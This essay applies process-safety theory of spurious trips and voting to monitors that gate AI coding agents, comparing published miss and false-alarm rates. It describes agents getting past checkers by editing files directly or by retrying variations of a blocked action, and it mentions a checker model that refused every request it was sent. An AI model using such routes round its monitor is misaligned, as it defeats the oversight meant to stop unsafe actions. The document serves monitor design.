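False trips also reduce trust in the protection. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) warns that operators may respond to frequent false trips by bypassing the protection, sometimes permanently. Software users behave similarly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of the coding agent's users had at some point run it with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

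IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function. Ye says that safety engineers often overlook this requirement and that the standard gives no formula for calculating the rate.

Some consultants use spurious trip levels (STLs), which are modelled on SILs. At STL 1, the average probability that a function trips because of its own internal failure is between 1% and 10%. At STL 2 it is between 0.1% and 1%, and the scale continues without an upper limit. A company picks the level according to what a false trip would cost. In one example, level 1 covers trips costing €100,000 to €500,000, and level 6 covers those costing €20 million to €50 million.

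Neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 defines spurious trip levels (STLs), and each company sets its own cost bands, so "STL 2" means little to an outsider. The levels also cover only trips caused by faults in the safety system, whereas most needless blocks by an agent monitor happen when a working monitor misjudges a harmless action. Lundteigen and Rausand classify such cases separately as false demands, and give the example of a fire detector that reacts to reflected sunlight. For an agent monitor, a false-alarm rate with a description of the test set is more useful than a level.

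### Voting

Plants often fit several sensors for one hazard and choose how many must agree before the system trips. In two-out-of-three voting, written 2oo3, the system trips when at least two of three channels signal a hazard. Suppose the channels err independently, each missing a hazard with probability p and raising a false alarm on a harmless state with probability q.

- **1oo1:** A single channel misses with probability p and raises a false alarm with probability q.
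- **1oo2:** The system trips if either channel signals. It misses only if both miss, with probability p². It stays quiet in a harmless state only if both stay quiet, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q².
- **2oo2:** The system trips only if both channels signal, so the two results change places. It misses with probability 2p − p² and raises a false alarm with probability q².
- **2oo3:** The system misses if exactly two channels miss, with probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, with probability p³. These add up to 3p² − 2p³. By the same argument, the false-alarm rate is 3q² − 2q³.

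The beta-factor model extends this to shared errors. A 1oo2 system misses only when both channels miss, with probability J ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)². A 2oo2 system misses when either channel does, with probability 2p − J. The miss rate for 2oo3 is about βp + 3u² − 2u³, where u = (1 − β)p. Replacing p with q and again swapping the 1oo2 and 2oo2 formulas gives the false-alarm rates.

Lundteigen and Rausand recommend a separate β for false alarms because their causes can differ from those of misses. For example, jamming can stop a valve from closing but can't make it close too early. In the table, each channel has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the shared case, β for misses is 0.46, the value for the Haiku and Opus judges. The same value is assumed for false alarms, though there is no comparable measurement for them.

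| Voting | Missed, independent | False alarms, independent | Missed, shared errors | False alarms, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 1oo2 | 1% | 9.8% | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| 2oo2 | 19% | 0.3% | 15.1% | 2.4% |
| 2oo3 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

With two channels, a designer can reduce either spurious trips or missed hazards, but only by increasing the other. Adding a third channel and using two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting reduces both, so plants often choose it where a false trip is expensive. The benefit is much smaller when the channels share errors. Three judges that make many of the same mistakes roughly halve each error rate, at three times the running cost.

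Plants gain more because their channels fail at separate moments and technicians repair them in between. In Ye's formula, a 2oo3 group trips falsely at a rate of 6(1 − β)²λ²D + βλ, where λ is one channel's false-trip rate, D is the average repair time, and β is the fraction of false trips that come from a shared cause. If each sensor trips falsely once in 20 years, a repair takes three days, and β is 5%, a 1oo2 pair trips falsely every 10 years and a 2oo3 group about every 380. Shared causes account for over 95% of the 2oo3 group's false trips.

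#### Voting inside agent monitors

Designers of agent monitors often use voting without calling it that. A monitor that blocks an action if any one of its rules fires is a one-out-of-many system, so its false alarms add up. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) measured this effect for a product that checks each action against 23 rules. The checkers were decision models, which return a probability for each question without writing any text. One of them, Jev 1.14, wrongly matched about 2.5% of the rules that didn't apply. If those errors were independent, at least one rule would fire on 1 − 0.975²³ = 44% of harmless actions. The measured figure was 30.6% (77 of 252), presumably because several rules tended to misfire on the same action.

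Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces permission prompts with an automatic check, works like 2oo2. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a second stage that reasons about the actions the first flags. The monitor blocks an action only if both stages flag it. As the formulas predict, adding the second stage reduced false alarms, from 8.5% to 0.4%, and increased misses on a set of real dangerous actions, from 6.6% to 17%.

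### Base rates and the choice of threshold

The data platform's agent proposes 20 unsafe and 1,980 safe destructive actions a year. A monitor with the single-channel error rates from the table would block 18 of the unsafe actions and 0.05 × 1,980 = 99 of the safe ones, so only 18 of its 117 blocks, or 15%, would be correct. If the monitor caught all 20 unsafe actions but still blocked 99 safe ones, only 20 of its 119 blocks would be correct.

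In general, if a fraction b of proposals is unsafe, the share of blocks that are right is:

b(1 − p) / (b(1 − p) + (1 − b)q)

For half the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. The share of correct blocks also falls as the agent improves. If only two proposals a year were unsafe, fewer than 2% of the blocks would be correct, even though the monitor hadn't changed, and staff could easily conclude that it had stopped working.

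A low share of correct blocks can still be worth accepting, depending on what each error costs. Suppose a monitor estimates that an action is unsafe with probability r. Allowing the action has an expected cost of r × M, where M is the cost of a missed hazard. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − r) × F, where F is the cost of a needless block. Blocking is cheaper when:

r > F / (F + M)

If a needless block costs $20 of someone's time and a wrong deletion costs $1,000 to fix, the monitor should block any deletion whose probability of being wrong is above 20/1,020, or about 2%. It should therefore block many actions that are probably safe. The 99 needless blocks cost $1,980 a year, and the 18 correct ones save $18,000.

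The rule needs probabilities that mean something, and a model's stated confidence often doesn't. Zheng and colleagues asked three small models how confident they were in each proposed action. The answers separated safe proposals from unsafe ones about as well as chance, and 87% of them fell in the top tenth of the scale. A team can avoid relying on such numbers by running the monitor on labelled cases at several settings and choosing the setting with the lowest total cost:

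yearly cost = 20 × miss rate × M + 1,980 × false-alarm rate × F

Designers can use the same formula to choose a voting arrangement. With shared errors and the prices above, the first three arrangements in the table each cost about $4,000 a year, while 2oo3 costs about $2,100, not counting the extra model calls. If a miss cost more than about $18,000, 1oo2 would become the cheapest because it misses slightly less often. The right arrangement therefore varies between actions on the same platform.

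### Error rates of agent monitors

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking and travel tasks, some with an attacker's instructions planted in the data. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded GPT-4o runs from the benchmark through a monitor with five general rules, including one that requires approval before a deletion or payment. At least one rule fired in 70.1% of the successful attacks and in 29.3% of the harmless runs (36 of 123; 95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%).

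The false-alarm rate is high because AgentDojo gives the user one message at the start and no later turn in which to approve anything. The runs therefore contain no approvals, and the rules fire on every risky type of action. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work consists largely of payments, they fired in 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking. They did not rerun the tasks, so the 29.3% is the share of runs in which a block would have occurred, and some of those agents might have finished another way.

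Anthropic tested auto mode, the permission checker in its commercial coding agent, and published the results before April 2026. It reported a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is based on 10,000 actions by its staff, but the miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same product on 128 tasks designed to leave the limits of the user's permission unclear. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later tested three products on these tasks.

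| Monitor and date | Test set | Unsafe or unauthorised actions missed | Harmless or authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, before April 2026 | Company's own actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Unclear permissions, 160 actions that reached the checker | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | Unclear permissions | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
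| Codex, November 2026 | Unclear permissions | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Qwen Code, November 2026 | Unclear permissions | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

In the April test, the overall miss rate was higher still, at 81.0%. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the checker. When an agent couldn't find the expected command, it often edited the underlying file instead, much as an agent can bypass a gateway by reaching the database another way.

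The November figures suggest that the checkers could barely distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Codex and Qwen Code even blocked a larger share of the authorised actions, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. These rates also reflect information missing from the checkers' input, not just the models' judgement. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. For example, a user asked for old files to be deleted without saying that only their own files counted. No checker could work that out from its input, just as no monitor can determine whether a command to fill a tank is safe without a reading of the tank's level.

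A fail-safe default can also produce false alarms. Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen (2016), in *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, point out that systems designed to shut down when a part fails or the power goes out are prone to spurious activation. Claude Code similarly blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict. When Yang and colleagues replaced the checker's model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but the new model had refused all 197 second-stage requests. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. A team that measured only misses would have concluded that the monitor had become much better.

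### Human review

Passing uncertain cases to a person seems to avoid the choice between spurious trips and missed hazards. Plants have good reason to do this with alarms. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) points out that a person can diagnose a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown.

Plants nevertheless give this safeguard little credit. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an ordinary safety alarm with an operator response can reduce risk by a factor of at most 10. Claiming more requires treating the alarm, the operator and the equipment as a safety instrumented system and meeting IEC 61511. In practice, *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that some companies allowed no credit and others a factor of 100.

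HSE (2016) refuses even the factor of 10 if the operator depends on the ordinary control system's sensor, acts through equipment that belongs to another protection layer, or has other demands on their time. According to Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, the alarm-system guide EEMUA 191 calls for a written response to each safety alarm that is simple, obvious and always the same, and for training in that response. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* allows the factor of 10 only after adding up the time the operator needs to decide and to act. Nuisance alarms undermine these measures because they make human failure more likely, as an article in Chemical Engineering Progress (2017) notes.

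Permission prompts in coding agents meet few of these conditions. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, though this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each had a coding session in which the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command.

| Who objected to the dangerous command | Commands, of 1,053 |
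|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 |
| Auto mode only | 800 |
| The tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of hazards and auto mode caught 89%. A safeguard that catches 13.6% reduces risk by a factor of 1.16, far below the factor of 10 that a plant may claim. The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

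By the four counts, letting either the monitor or the person block a command (1oo2) would lower the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the person could overrule the monitor (2oo2), only the 137 commands that both caught would be stopped, and the miss rate would rise to 87%. The data platform's 20 unsafe proposals a year would then lead to about 17 harmful actions instead of two. Sending every block to a tired reviewer can therefore remove most of the monitor's protection.

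These results call for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode on these sessions. The testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user. They also saw the dangerous command among routine prompts, whereas someone who receives a few flagged cases a week, with the reason for each, may look more carefully. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them.

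The platform's monitor would flag 117 actions a year, about one every two working days, which is a reasonable load for one person. That person should own the data, see the references the monitor itself found, and have a written rule for refusing. If nobody answers, the action should stay blocked. The team can also test the reviewer as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that cannot execute and recording the answer. Without such a test, the team can only guess that review reduces risk tenfold.

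### Lowering both errors at once

Moving a threshold trades misses for false alarms, but better information can reduce both. Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to each request, for example that the agent may delete only the user's own files, for one named component, in the development area. They then reran each product's checker on the same recorded actions.

| Checker | Missed before | Missed after | Falsely blocked before | Falsely blocked after |
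|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would write worse ones. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorised action, so there were also fewer demands on the monitor.

Giving the monitor more state without the limits helped much less. In a test that pooled ten model settings, adding tool output and each object's current owner and status left the miss rate close to 60%, though false blocks fell from 25% to 16%. When the limits were stated, the same additions cut the miss rate from 9% to 1%. A monitor needs to know a file's owner to apply a rule about whose files are off limits, but it can make little use of that information without the rule.

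Anthropic has made similar changes to auto mode. The checker now receives the state of a code repository before a command runs that could discard unsaved work. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public. After these and other changes, its miss rate on attacks written by the evaluator Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report whether the false alarm rate on harmless work changed.

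#### Narrower conditions

A rule that describes a hazard precisely fires on less harmless activity. In the AgentDojo banking tasks, a rule triggered by any payment fired in 44% of harmless runs. When Kekatos and colleagues narrowed it to payments to someone who had never appeared in the account's records, the figure fell to 24%. Detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%, so the change improved the balance between spurious trips and missed attacks but did not reduce both. The effect is clearer in commit guards, where a check of the safety conditions blocked none of the harmless changes that a version check often blocked.

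Beno reduced both missed hazards and spurious trips by adding examples and counterexamples to each one-sentence rule. For Jev 1.14, the share of hazards detected rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and interruptions of harmless actions fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. On 16 new kinds of task, interruptions fell from 15 to 4 of 60. The cases were synthetic, and Beno's company sells the product, but 22 of the 23 models in the follow-up detected more hazards on the new tasks with the longer rules, so the gain doesn't depend on one model. It takes little effort to write two or three counterexamples for each rule, such as a deletion that only moves a file to the recycle bin.

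#### Reversible actions and graded responses

Making an action reversible reduces the cost of a miss. If the platform moves deleted files to a store from which staff can recover them for 30 days, a wrong deletion might cost $50 instead of $1,000. The threshold then rises from 2% to 20/70, or 29%, so the monitor can allow many doubtful deletions that it would otherwise block. Each miss costs less and spurious trips become rarer, although the monitor's judgement is no better.

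A monitor can also use different thresholds for different responses. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that detects agents going round in circles. At a strict threshold, it raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failing runs. At a looser one, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The paper suggests resetting the agent automatically at the strict threshold and alerting a person at the looser one. On a platform where few runs fail, much less than 86.4% of the looser threshold's alarms would be correct, because more of them would come from successful runs.

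Plants sometimes delay a trip. In a steam plant case study in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a lower trip point acts only after a set time, which gives the control system a chance to recover from a less severe failure. The data platform could hold a deletion for ten minutes when its two sources of references disagree, then read both again. This would clear false alarms caused by a brief timeout, and the delay would do almost no harm because nobody is waiting for the job.

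Auto mode limits the disruption from false alarms by letting the agent continue. After a block, Claude Code receives the reason and tries another approach, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 checked actions before false alarms alone caused 20 blocks, compared with only 400 at a rate of 5%.

The same leniency gives an unsafe plan several chances. If a checker missed 17% of dangerous actions and judged each attempt independently, an agent that tried three versions of the same action would get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Real attempts are less independent, but the risk is still clear for irreversible actions. After refusing one of these, the monitor should record the target as well as the command, and refuse every further attempt on that target until its state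 changes or a person has looked at it.
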